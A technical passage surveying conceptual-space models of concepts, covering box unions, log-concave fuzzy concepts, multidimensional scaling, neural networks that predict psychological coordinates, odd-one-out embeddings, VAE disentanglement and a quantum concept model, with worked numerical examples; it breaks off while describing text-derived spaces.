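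Bechberger and Kühnberger wanted the correlations to be part of the geometry. They adopted the distances described earlier, Euclidean within a domain and added up across domains, and asked which regions are convex under them. This requires a definition of "between" that uses only distance. A point $y$ lies between $x$ and $z$ if going through $y$ makes the trip no longer:

$$d(x,y)+d(y,z)=d(x,z).$$

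With Euclidean distance, only the points on the straight line from $x$ to $z$ satisfy this. With city-block distance, every point in the box with $x$ and $z$ at opposite corners does, because all routes from $x$ to $z$ through a street grid have the same length if they never double back.

Their example is the concept "child", with age and height as separate domains. For illustration, if 10 cm of height counts as much as one year of age, the distance between a two-year-old of 87 cm and a twelve-year-old of 150 cm is 10 + 6.3 = 16.3. A two-year-old of 150 cm is 6.3 from the first child and 10 from the second, which also adds up to 16.3. This unrealistically tall two-year-old therefore lies between two ordinary children, so the concept must include it if the concept is convex.

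When every domain has one dimension, boxes are the only convex regions. A domain with several dimensions, such as colour, can have convex regions of other shapes, but a convex concept must still include every combination of its colours and tastes. So if convexity depends on this distance, a convex concept can't represent any correlation between domains.

Using Euclidean distance everywhere would make a slanted ellipse of ages and heights convex. Bechberger and Kühnberger reject this option because the division into domains would lose its main effect on distance, and because experiments such as Johannesson's favour adding up distances across domains. They give up convexity instead. They do not claim that their replacement for convexity is psychologically plausible, and say they know of no data that would support such a claim.

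### Unions of overlapping boxes

The replacement is the star-shaped region, which only has to contain the points between each of its members and some central region. An easy way to build one is to take the union of several boxes that all overlap in a common area. The union is star-shaped around that area because each of its points lies in a box that also contains the whole common area and everything between the two.

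The concept "child" could be represented by two overlapping boxes, one covering ages 1 to 7 and heights from 70 to 125 cm, and the other covering ages 6 to 12 and heights from 110 to 160 cm. The boxes overlap for six- and seven-year-olds between 110 and 125 cm tall, who serve as the prototypes. A two-year-old who is 150 cm tall is in neither box.

The star shape removes the worst corners of the single box but can't follow a diagonal. A one-year-old of 120 cm is still in the first box, and adding more boxes doesn't help. Every box has to contain the shared area, so any box that includes one-year-olds also includes one-year-olds of 125 cm.

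Polytopes that span several domains would fit better, but Bechberger and Kühnberger found that the number of constraints needed to keep them star-shaped grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A learning program would have to check these constraints whenever it adjusted a concept. Boxes have only one constraint, that they must all overlap.

The union of boxes, $S$, is the core of the concept, and membership falls off outside it. The degree to which a point $x$ belongs to the concept is

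$$\mu(x)=\mu_0\cdot\max_{y\in S}\,e^{-c\,d(x,y)}.$$

This is the exponential similarity formula again, applied to the core point nearest to $x$. The number $\mu_0$ is the highest possible membership, usually 1, and $c$ sets how quickly membership drops. The distance $d$ uses the salience weights, so membership drops faster along more salient dimensions.

With $c=1$, a two-year-old of 160 cm is 35 cm too tall for the first box, a distance of 3.5, and four years too young for the second, a distance of 4. Membership depends on the smaller distance, so it is $e^{-3.5}$, or about 0.03. To get a sharp boundary, a program can keep all points whose membership is at least $\alpha$. These points lie within a distance of $-\ln(\alpha/\mu_0)/c$ from the core. For $\alpha=0.5$ that distance is 0.69, or about eight months of age or 7 cm of height. Every such cut is star-shaped around the same centre.

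### Operations on concepts

Bechberger and Kühnberger published their model as a Python program with a small space of fruits. Hue runs from 0 for purple to 1 for red, roundness measures how much of its bounding circle a fruit fills, and sweetness is the relative amount of sugar. The core of "apple" consists of three boxes:

| Box | Hue | Roundness | Sweetness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.35–0.50 |
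| 2 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.40–0.55 |
| 3 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.45–0.60 |

Intersecting two concepts gives a concept that satisfies both. "Red" covers hues from 0.90 to 1.00 and overlaps only with the third box, so the core of "red apple" has sweetness values from 0.45 to 0.60, while the values for apples in general start at 0.35. The program can therefore infer from redness that an apple is fairly sweet, which it could not do with a single box for "apple".

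If the two cores don't overlap, the program lowers the membership threshold until the two fuzzy regions first touch, and the place where they touch becomes the new core. This oddly gives "red Granny Smith" the hue that lemons have in this space. Granny Smiths have hues from 0.55 to 0.60, but with the program's values of $c$, the regions touch at a hue of 0.73 and a membership of 0.04. Bechberger and Kühnberger describe a better procedure for such cases. For "purple banana", the program first removes colour from "banana" and then intersects the result with "purple", so the new colour replaces the old one. A low maximum membership indicates that the two concepts are incompatible and need this procedure.

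Dropping domains is a projection. For example, projecting "apple" onto colour gives the property of being apple-coloured. Projections lose correlations, so if a program projects "apple" onto colour and onto the other two domains separately and then intersects the results, it gets a single large box that includes apples that are both very green and very sweet.

A union makes a more general concept, such as "citrus fruit" from "lemon" and "orange". The cores of these two don't overlap, so the program has to stretch both boxes until they meet, for instance at the midpoint of their centres. This can make the new concept include objects that don't belong. The stretched orange box covers hues from 0.80 to 0.90, roundness from about 0.73 to 1.00 and sweetness from 0.35 to 0.70, so an apple with a hue of 0.85, a roundness of 0.75 and a sweetness of 0.50 becomes a full member of "citrus fruit".

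Subsethood measures how far one concept lies inside another:

$$\mathrm{Sub}(A,B)=\frac{M(A\cap B)}{M(A)}.$$

Here $M$ is the size of a concept, which is its membership integrated over the whole space. To keep the result between 0 and 1, the program uses the weights and the $c$ of the second concept for both sizes. The core of "Granny Smith" lies entirely inside the first apple box, so its subsethood in "apple" is 1. The same formula is used for implications such as "if it is an apple, it is red". On the hue dimension, apples span 0.5 and red apples 0.1, and with $c=20$ the fuzzy edges add 0.1 to each, so the result is $0.2/0.6$, or a third. This is a share of the range of apple hues, so it would still be a third if nearly all real apples were red. Rickard's table, by contrast, contains frequencies.

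### Mixtures instead of distances

Bolt, Coecke and colleagues (2017), in *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I*, keep convexity but drop its connection with distance. They start from a convex algebra, a set of points with a mixing operation that takes some points, with weights that add up to 1, and returns another point. A mixture of one point has to be that point, and a mixture of mixtures has to equal the single mixture that results from multiplying the weights. For numbers, mixing means taking a weighted average. The definition also covers spaces without numbers, such as a tree of foods, where the mixture of apples and bananas is the lowest category that includes both, "fruit", whatever the weights.

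A concept is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. A conceptual space is a product of simpler convex spaces, and mixing in the product uses the same weights for every coordinate, which is enough to allow correlations between coordinates. For example, an equal mixture of the two children from before is a seven-year-old of 118.5 cm, and no choice of weights produces a two-year-old of 150 cm. Bolt and colleagues give the diagonal of a square as an example of a convex region that no pair of intervals describes.

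Their approach contains no distances, which they say further work could add, so a program can't measure how similar two objects are with it alone. Adding city-block distance between domains would bring back the mismatch that worried Bechberger and Kühnberger, because points that lie between two members of a concept under that distance could fall outside the concept.

Bolt and colleagues also make little use of correlations in their own example. They define "banana" by combining ranges of colours, tastes and textures. Intersecting it with "yellow" narrows the range of colours but not the range of tastes, so a yellow banana can still be 75 percent bitter, just as a green one can.

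They mainly want to use grammar to compute the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its words. To do this, they can treat an adjective as a relation between points instead of a region, which lets the range of textures that count as "soft" depend on the noun. On a texture scale from 0 for liquid to 1 for solid, they count a banana as soft up to 0.35 and an apple up to 0.6. Negation remains a problem because whatever lies outside a convex region usually isn't convex.

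### Membership functions that multiply

The concepts of Bolt and colleagues have sharp boundaries. *A Categorical Semantics of Fuzzy Concepts in Conceptual Spaces* (Tull, 2021) extends their approach to graded membership, where a concept is a function $C$ that assigns each point a number from 0 to 1. Gärdenfors had suggested a natural condition for such functions, called quasi-concavity, which requires the value at any point between two others to be at least the lower of their two values. For any threshold, the points with values at or above it then form a convex region.

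The difficulty appears when someone combines two concepts from different domains by multiplying them. Tull's example uses two dimensions from 0 to 1, with $C(x)=1-x/2$ on the first and $D(y)=(y^2+1)/2$ on the second. Each function is quasi-concave. Their product is 0.5 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but halfway between them it falls to $0.75\times0.625$, or about 0.47, so the combined concept is not quasi-concave.

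Tull therefore requires fuzzy concepts to be log-concave:

$$C\big(px+(1-p)y\big)\;\ge\;C(x)^{p}\,C(y)^{1-p}$$

for all points $x$ and $y$ and every $p$ from 0 to 1. At the halfway point, membership has to be at least the geometric mean of the values at the two ends. The function $D$ fails this test, since its value in the middle is 0.625 and the geometric mean of 0.5 and 1 is 0.71. Log-concave functions can be multiplied safely because the inequality for the product is just the two separate inequalities multiplied together.

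Tull also proves that every fuzzy concept must be log-concave if all fuzzy concepts are quasi-concave, the product of any two is again a fuzzy concept, and all functions of the form $\lambda^{-x}$ on the interval [0, 1], with $\lambda\ge1$, are fuzzy concepts. This result depends on combining concepts by multiplication. Bechberger and Kühnberger instead take the smaller of the two memberships, which preserves quasi-concavity without any further condition. The two rules can also give very different results when there are many domains. An object that fits each of ten domains to degree 0.9 has a combined membership of 0.9 under the minimum rule and 0.35 under multiplication.

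Log-concavity has another advantage for machine learning. A network that estimates an object's position from an image makes some error, so its output is better described as a probability distribution over positions. The object's membership is then the average of $C$ over that distribution. Tull shows that if the noise is log-concave too, as Gaussian noise is, this average is again a log-concave function of the input, so one can chain noisy steps and still have a fuzzy concept at the end. Tull also notes that neural networks learn graded concepts more easily than sharp ones, because gradient descent needs functions that change gradually.

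A simple way to make a log-concave concept is to start from a convex core $P$ and let membership fall off like a Gaussian curve:

$$C(x)=e^{-d(x,P)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $d(x,P)$ is the distance to the nearest point of the core and $\sigma$ sets the width of the fuzzy edge. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising and Learning a Quantum Model of Concepts*, show a "banana" of this kind, whose prototypes include a yellow, sweet banana and a green, bitter one. Its core slants across colour and taste, so the correlation that was missing from the earlier banana is now part of the concept.

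The core for "child" can likewise be a straight line from a one-year-old of 75 cm to a twelve-year-old of 150 cm. The table compares this version, using Euclidean distance and $\sigma=1$, with the two earlier boxes and with a single box for ages 1 to 12 and heights from 70 to 160 cm.

| Age and height | One box | Two boxes | Slanted core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, 87 cm | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1 year, 120 cm | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
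| 2 years, 160 cm | 1 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| 13 years, 155 cm | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

Only the slanted core excludes the 120 cm one-year-old. Some of the other differences arise because the boxes have exponential fuzzy edges and the slanted core has a Gaussian one. A single box with an exponential edge is log-concave too, but the two-box concept isn't, because its region bends around a corner.

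### Ordering concepts by generality

*Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (Clark, Lerchner and colleagues, 2021) focuses on which concepts are more general than others, and less on their shapes. It defines a concept as an incomplete list of features and values. The concept of a cannonball, for example, includes black, round and heavy but leaves out position, which doesn't matter. Removing features from the list makes the concept more general, and the empty list applies to everything. Any two concepts have a generalization, which consists of whatever they share. They can also be unified into a more specific concept, unless their values clash, as black and red do.

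This fails when the values are exact numbers, since two reds at 3.15 and 3.16 on some colour dimension would have nothing in common. Clark and colleagues therefore let the values be sets of numbers, which makes "dark red" more specific than "red" because its set is smaller. The sets need not be convex, so swans can be black or white without any being grey. But a learner that may use any set can no longer generalise from a few examples to the cases between them.

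### What each choice costs in readability

A box is easy to read because it is a list of ranges. Anyone can check whether a fruit has a hue between 0.70 and 1.00 and a sweetness between 0.45 and 0.60. If the fruit fails, the program can report which range it missed and by how much.

A union of boxes can still be read as several such lists joined by "or", but its explanations are less stable. The two-year-old of 160 cm is closer to the first box, so the program would report that the child is 35 cm too tall. If height were weighted slightly more and age slightly less, the second box would be closer, and the program would report that the same child is four years too young.

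With a slanted region, the reason for a low score may not lie in any single dimension. Some children are two years old and some are 160 cm tall, but a two-year-old who is 160 cm tall would be strange. The phrase "too tall for its age" describes this problem better than a box's message about age or height alone, but such phrases are harder to find when there are more than two dimensions. In *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (Tull, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023), a concept can be a multivariate Gaussian, with a typical value and a spread for each dimension and a covariance for each pair of dimensions. Setting all the covariances to zero makes the concept about as easy to read as a box, but removes its correlations. If the covariances are kept, a concept with ten dimensions has 45 of them, and a low score can depend on all of them at once.

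## Learning the dimensions from human judgements and images

A program can compare two fruits by hue, roundness and sweetness only if it has their coordinates on those dimensions. Instruments can measure some of these, but not how the shape of a lamp or the surface of a rock appears to people, and often nobody knows in advance which dimensions people use. Psychologists therefore usually ask people how similar things are, then look for an arrangement of points whose distances match the answers.

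### Multidimensional scaling

Participants see two items at a time and rate how different they are. The researcher averages the ratings and enters them in a table with one number per pair. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns this table into a map, much as one could reconstruct a map of a country from the distances between its towns. A program starts with some arrangement of points and keeps shifting them to lower the stress, which measures the mismatch between the map and the ratings. The standard formula comes from the statistician Joseph Kruskal:

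$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ on the map, and $\hat d_{ij}$ is the target distance based on the ratings. In metric scaling, the target is the rating itself, up to a change of units. In nonmetric scaling, the program may choose any targets, as long as a pair that people rated as more different never gets a smaller target. Nonmetric scaling is safer when a rating of 6 may not mean twice as different as a rating of 3. Dividing by the squared distances prevents the program from lowering the stress by shrinking the whole map.

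Suppose people find a lemon, an orange and a banana all equally different, with a rating of 1 for every pair. On a line, one fruit has to lie between the other two, and the best metric solution has distances of 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, which gives a stress of 0.33. In a plane, the fruits can form an equilateral triangle with zero stress. An extra dimension never worsens the best fit, so a researcher who looked only for the lowest stress would end up with too many dimensions. Researchers usually stop when another dimension brings little improvement or has no sensible interpretation.

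The axes of the finished map have no names, and if distance is Euclidean, rotating the map doesn't change the stress. To find directions they can name, researchers ask other people to rate the same items on particular qualities, such as shininess. They then choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot x+b$ is as close as possible to the rating of the item at $x$. The vector $w$ points in the direction of increasing shininess.

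*Training Deep Networks to Construct a Psychological Feature Space* (Sanders and Nosofsky, 2020) describes a map of 360 rock photographs that Nosofsky and co-workers had built in this way. The researchers rotated its eight dimensions to match people's ratings of individual qualities. Six are easy to interpret: lightness of colour, grain size, roughness, shininess, organization (neat layers or fragments stuck together at random) and chromaticity (vivid or dull colours). A seventh seems to be related to shape. The eighth was unclear at first, and later work interpreted it as red versus green.

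The main drawback is the number of judgements needed. For $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so with one rating per pair, 100 items need 4,950 judgements and 1,000 items need 499,500. The 360 rocks have 64,620 pairs. Participants made 198,555 judgements over two studies, but in the table used to make the original map, most pairs had only one or two ratings and many had none. *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces* mentions an alternative in which participants build the space directly by arranging the items. An arrangement of 20 items gives 190 distances at once, but on a flat surface a participant can express only two dimensions at a time.

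Adding new items also takes a lot of work. To add a 101st item to a map of 100, researchers have to collect ratings comparing it with the others and run the scaling again. Repeating this for each photograph isn't feasible in a system that sorts thousands a day.

### Placing new items with a neural network

A neural network can learn from pictures of items paired with their MDS coordinates. It can then predict a new item's coordinates from its picture, without further ratings. However, networks usually need many more examples than a psychological study provides.

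*Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2021) uses convolutional neural networks to map images into a psychological space for shape. The space came from an earlier study by Bechberger and Scheibel, in which 62 people rated the visual similarity of 60 line drawings from twelve categories, such as birds, buildings and appliances. Three to five dimensions kept the space both compact and reasonably accurate. Categories whose members look alike formed small convex regions that did not overlap, and directions in the space matched people's ratings of aspect ratio, line curvature and orientation. Gärdenfors had conceded that nobody could test whether shape concepts are convex until someone specified a shape domain. This space is one attempt to specify that domain, although 60 drawings are a small sample.

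To get more training data, Bechberger and Kühnberger made 2,000 variants of each drawing by changing its size and position. They did not mirror or rotate the drawings, because orientation is meaningful in this space. They also trained the network on a secondary task, using 82,500 sketches from other collections. Some versions of the network classified the object in the sketch into one of 277 classes, while others reconstructed the picture from their own compressed representation.

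Each network was tested only on drawings that it had not seen in any version. The main measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average position. In the four-dimensional space, the best network reached 0.58 after learning to name objects and predict coordinates at the same time. Training on names first and fitting the coordinates afterwards gave 0.52, and networks that redrew the pictures reached 0.42 at most.

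Bechberger and Kühnberger suggest that redrawing requires a network to store every local detail, while naming depends on the overall shape. In line with this, the altered versions of a drawing ended up close together inside the naming networks but not inside the redrawing ones. The best network's predictions were 0.59 away from the correct point on average, compared with 0.99 for always guessing the centre. The highest $R^2$ for any number of dimensions was 0.61, in a two-dimensional space. Bechberger and Kühnberger call this clearly not good enough for practical applications.

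Sanders and Nosofsky did better with the rocks, using six times as many items. They took a network already trained to classify more than a million ordinary photographs, replaced its last layer and trained it to output the eight coordinates. They used 180 rocks for training, 90 for choosing the settings and 90 for the final test, and they averaged the predictions of ten such networks. On the test rocks, $R^2$ was 0.77. Predictions were best for lightness and chromaticity and worst for shape and roughness, so a sentence about a rock's lightness would be more trustworthy than one about its roughness. The map itself also contributed to the error, since some of the rocks that the network misplaced had bumpy surfaces but were on the map's smooth side.

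Sanders and Nosofsky then checked whether the same dimensions would reappear in a new set of rocks. They collected similarity ratings for 120 other rocks of the same types, built a second map and compared it with direct ratings of each quality. The correlation was 0.92 for lightness, 0.86 for shininess, 0.80 for chromaticity and 0.79 for grain size, but only 0.54 for roughness and 0.57 for organization. The interpretable dimensions a study finds can thus depend partly on which items it includes.

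They also asked whether the space could predict how people learn categories. In their experiment, 125 participants learned ten types of rock from two examples each and then classified those examples and new ones. The model of their answers uses the exponential similarity $s_{ij}$ between a rock $i$ and each example $j$. The probability of choosing type $J$ is

$$P(J\mid i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in J}s_{ij}}{\sum_K\sum_{k\in K}s_{ik}},$$

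which is the rock's total similarity to the examples of that type, divided by its total similarity to all the examples.

This model accounted for 90 percent of the variation in people's answers when it used coordinates from human ratings, and 88 percent when it used the coordinates that the networks had predicted. The figure fell to 78 percent when Sanders and Nosofsky instead used the internal representation of the ordinary photograph network. The human judgements had therefore provided information that training on object names alone had not.

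They also found that the ratings miss some subtle qualities that help tell rock types apart, because people ignore these qualities when they judge similarity in general. Adding dimensions for such qualities raised the fit from 90 to 94 percent with coordinates from human ratings and from 88 to 91 percent with predicted coordinates, although these models also had 13 more adjustable parameters. For someone who wants an interpretable classifier, this omission matters more than a few percentage points of fit, because a space built from general similarity ratings may lack the quality on which an expert's classification depends, and explanations in that space can't include it.

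### Using ready-made vectors

Both networks still depend on a large rating study. In *Cheaper Spaces*, Moullec and Douven (2024) propose replacing the ratings with prebuilt semantic vector spaces, such as word embeddings. The distance between two words replaces a human judgement, and adding another item requires only looking up its vector. They conclude that some of these spaces can approximate human similarity judgements quickly and at low cost, but a designer still needs at least a few human ratings to find out whether a given space works for a given subject.

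The quality of such vectors varies a good deal. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared older word embeddings with vectors from Llama 3 70B, a large language model. They gave the model some descriptions with the matching words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and took the model's internal representation just before it named the concept. On a standard set of 999 word pairs, similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText, a widely used word embedding.

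Xu and colleagues also tested how well the vectors could predict which of three pictures people had picked as the least similar to the other two. The language model's vectors were right in 52 percent of cases and FastText's in 43 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Both fell short of the highest accuracy possible given how much people disagree with one another.

Ready-made word vectors also have two problems that a rating study with photographs avoids. A word has the same vector whichever object it refers to, so the vector for "apple" can't distinguish a bruised apple from a fresh one. And although people don't have to rate similarity, they still have to search the vector space for directions they can name.

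### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

People can judge similarity by picking the odd one out of three objects instead of rating pairs on a scale. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. The third object provides context for comparing the other two. For example, replacing the car with a pink dress might make the flamingo's colour more relevant.

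The largest collection of such choices belongs to THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the collection contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. That covers less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, so a model has to infer the rest.

A method called SPoSE, short for sparse positive similarity embedding, infers them by giving each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, which is large when both score high on the same dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) gives the resulting probability that people choose object $k$ as the odd one out:

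$$P(k)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

In an invented example, the dimensions are "artificial", "wearable" and "animal", with the suit at (1.5, 1, 0), the car at (1.5, 0, 0) and the flamingo at (0, 0, 2). The dot product is 2.25 for the suit and the car and 0 for the other two pairs, so the flamingo is the odd one out with probability $e^{2.25}/(e^{2.25}+2)$, or 83 percent.

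Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the choices. It also adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers, which pushes most of them to zero. The penalty and the ban on negative numbers make the method favour a particular set of axes, which MDS can't do. Rotating all the lists together would leave every dot product unchanged, but it would usually make some numbers negative or increase the penalty. The axes therefore depend on the assumption that each object has a few qualities in positive amounts and none of the rest.

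Sparse, positive dimensions seem to suit the way people describe objects. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced the method, observes that they make it easy to see which objects score high on each dimension. A version from 2020 has 49 dimensions, and *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020) reports that people label them coherently. Some labels name categories, such as "animate" or "building", and others describe uses or materials, such as "can contain", "flammable" or "made of metal".

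Many of these dimensions, such as "building", are concepts rather than quality dimensions in Gärdenfors's sense. A system could truthfully report that it classified something as a church because of a high score on "building", but the user would learn little. Dimensions such as "flammable" are more useful because a person can check them without already knowing the classification.

Researchers can also give the odd-one-out task to AI models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Changde Du and colleagues, who collected choices from ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Applying SPoSE to each model's choices gave 66 dimensions with readable meanings, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". These dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones and with activity in brain regions that respond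 to particular categories, such as faces and places. Both models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how closely current models match people.

Readable dimensions don't guarantee that a machine compares objects as people do. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, another 2025 study, Florian Mahner and colleagues derived dimensions in a similar way from an image-classification network. Many appeared easy to interpret, but visual properties clearly dominated them, while people's dimensions reflected more of what the objects are and what they are used for. One reason for caution is that SPoSE is designed to find a few positive qualities per object, whether a person or a network makes the choices. Two dimensions can also share a label such as "animal-related" and still rank the same objects differently.

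### Why images alone do not determine the axes

It would be cheaper still to learn the dimensions from pictures, without asking anyone for judgements. A common tool for this is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to redraw the image from them. For each number, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. Training minimizes

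$$\text{reconstruction error}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution for the image $x$, and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian centred on zero. The KL divergence measures how far $q(z\mid x)$ is from $p(z)$ and is zero if they are identical. The reconstruction error falls when the encoder keeps more information about the image. The KL term keeps the encodings of all the images in one compact region of the space, with some overlap between neighbours.

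This formula does not require the dimensions to be interpretable. In 2017, Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a factor β. Tull and colleagues note that when β is above 1, individual dimensions can come to represent a nameable feature, such as the lighting of a face or the width of a chair. The encoder was trained without labels for these features. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

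Two years later, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone can't guarantee this result. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* shows that when data depend on two or more independent factors, the factors can be recombined in infinitely many ways that make each new coordinate depend on every factor but leave the overall distribution of the coordinates unchanged.

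Suppose that the pictures vary only in size $s$ and redness $r$, and that both are independent and follow a standard Gaussian. Now define

$$u=\frac{s+r}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s-r}{\sqrt2}.$$

These two numbers are also independent and standard Gaussian, because the joint distribution of $s$ and $r$ is the same in every direction and the formulas only rotate it (and flip one axis). A decoder for $u$ and $v$ can recover $s$ and $r$ first and then draw the same pictures. Both descriptions predict the same pictures with the same frequencies, so more pictures wouldn't help tell them apart. Yet increasing $u$ makes a shape larger and redder at once, and no ordinary word describes that. For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each factor to a Gaussian, rotates them all and converts them back.

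Despite the theorem, training without labels can produce unmixed axes, because the design of a network can favour some axes over others, and sometimes these will be the ones people name. But Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and found that the random starting values and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also could not reliably identify the good models without labels.

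The information about the axes therefore has to come from another source. In later work, Locatello and others used labels for a small share of the images, or pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. In the rock study, people's ratings of individual qualities fixed the rotation of the map. SPoSE relies on its assumption that the qualities are sparse and positive. Another option is to label the training images and specify which dimension each label belongs to.

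### Labels as Gaussians

*The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022) uses such labels. Each label is a Gaussian on one dimension, and the network learns its mean and spread. These Gaussians replace the standard Gaussian in the KL term. If an image is labelled "green, medium, triangle, bottom", training pulls its colour coordinate towards the Gaussian for "green", its size coordinate towards the one for "medium", and so on. The combined concept is the product of its four Gaussians, so it is log-concave.

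The training data were 3,000 computer-generated pictures of a coloured shape on a plain background. Each picture had one of three labels in each of four domains. The label "red" covered a range of hues, some close to orange, and saturation and brightness varied at random. The model had two extra dimensions for anything the labels did not cover.

| Domain | Learned means | Accuracy on new pictures |
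|---|---|---|
| Colour | blue −0.77, green −0.08, red 0.83 | 100% |
| Size | small −0.93, medium −0.20, large 0.56 | 99% |
| Shape | triangle −0.49, circle 0.09, square 0.64 | 100% |
| Position | bottom −0.81, centre 0.04, top 1.07 | 97% |

To classify a picture, the model chooses the label whose Gaussian has the smallest KL divergence from the encoder's output. On one dimension, if the encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ and the label has mean $\mu_c$ and spread $\sigma_c$, the divergence is

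$$\ln\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}-\frac12.$$

For example, suppose the encoder places a shape at 0.6 on the colour dimension with a spread of 0.15. The learned spreads are about 0.17 for red and 0.12 for green and blue. The divergence is then 0.9 from red, 17 from green and 65 from blue, so the model labels the shape "red". A user can see these numbers, including how close the other labels came.

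Shaikh and colleagues call the task trivial for a well-trained network and use it only to check that the learned concepts work, so the high accuracy isn't remarkable. More interestingly, the model put "medium" between "small" and "large", although the labels contain no information about their order. In a second data set, it arranged seven colours as blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow and green, which is the order of the rainbow, starting at blue and wrapping round from violet to red.

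This arrangement also distorts some distances between colours, because the model has only a line for hue and must cut the colour circle somewhere. Here the cut falls between green and blue, so these neighbouring colours end up at opposite ends of the dimension, and green appears less similar to blue than to red. Other training runs put different colours at the ends. A designer who knows the structure of the domain could avoid the problem by giving hue two coordinates.

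The dimensions are not perfectly separate, either. Some information about size appeared in one of the two additional dimensions, and some in the spreads on the colour dimension, though the means on that dimension still depended only on colour. If the decoder or a later program uses this information, an explanation based on the four named coordinates will omit part of what determined the output.

Labelling every picture in four domains takes a lot of work, so Shaikh and colleagues tried training the model with fewer labels per picture. They replaced each missing label with "any", an equal mixture of all the Gaussians on that dimension. With two labels per picture, accuracy was at least 98 percent in every domain. With one, the model was harder to train, and accuracy dropped to 95 percent for size and 92 percent for position. They doubled the number of pictures each time they halved the labels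 per picture, so the total stayed at 12,000 labels. The experiment therefore shows that the labels can be spread over more pictures, but not that fewer labels in total would be enough.

### The quantum version

The Conceptual VAE can't learn a correlation between domains, because its Gaussians have no covariances. Tull and colleagues used the mathematics of quantum computing to test another way of representing such correlations. An ordinary neural network takes a picture as input and outputs settings for four qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), one for each domain. Each concept is a learned measurement on these qubits, which gives the probability that the concept fits the picture. Tull and colleagues simulated the qubits on a conventional computer.

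On the same coloured shapes, this model was about as accurate as the Conceptual VAE, with 100 percent for colour and shape, 97 percent for size and 96 percent for position. Tull and colleagues then invented the concept "twike", which applies only to red circles and blue squares. A model that treats the domains independently can't learn it, because some twikes are red and some are square, but a red square is not a twike. They added entangling gates, which make the result for one qubit depend on another. With these gates between colour and shape, the model classified every test picture correctly.

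This does not demonstrate an advantage over conventional models, and Tull and colleagues do not claim one. They point out that "twike" can be described simply without entanglement, as a combination of "red circle" and "blue square", and they leave open whether the Conceptual VAE could learn the concept with covariances.

The quantum version is also harder to interpret. Each qubit's state corresponds to a point on a sphere, and no axis of the sphere stands for a nameable quality. When Tull and colleagues trained the model three times on the rainbow colours, the colours ended up in different places on the sphere each time. A user could see which colour concept a shape was closest to, but could not interpret its coordinates as amounts of any quality.

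## Finding the dimensions in text and language models

Film reviewers often mention whether a film was scary, slow or funny, so a large collection of reviews contains much of the information a psychologist would otherwise have to get by asking participants. The difficulty is turning the words into coordinates. Derrac and Schockaert (2015), in *Inducing semantic relations from conceptual spaces*, built spaces from word counts and then searched them for directions that matched individual words. Language models have since replaced the word counts, but researchers still represent a named feature as a direction.

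### Spaces built from reviews and tags

Derrac and Schockaert built a space of 1,383 types of place, such as bistros and castles, from the tags on 22.8 million photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing website. They built two more spaces, one of 15,000 films and one of 330 varieties of wine, from online reviews.

A raw count says little about a film, because words such as "film" and "plot" are common in every review. For each item $e$ and term $t$, they therefore computed a weight called positive pointwise mutual information:

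$$\mathrm{ppmi}(e,t)=\max\Big(0,\ \log\frac{p_{et}}{p_e\,p_t}\Big)$$

Here $p_{et}$ is the fraction of all words in the collection that are occurrences of $t$ in texts about $e$, $p_e$ is the fraction that are in texts about $e$, and $p_t$ is the fraction that are occurrences of $t$. If "spooky" is eight times as frequent in reviews of one film as in the whole collection, its weight for that film is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. A word that is no more frequent than average gets a weight of 0.

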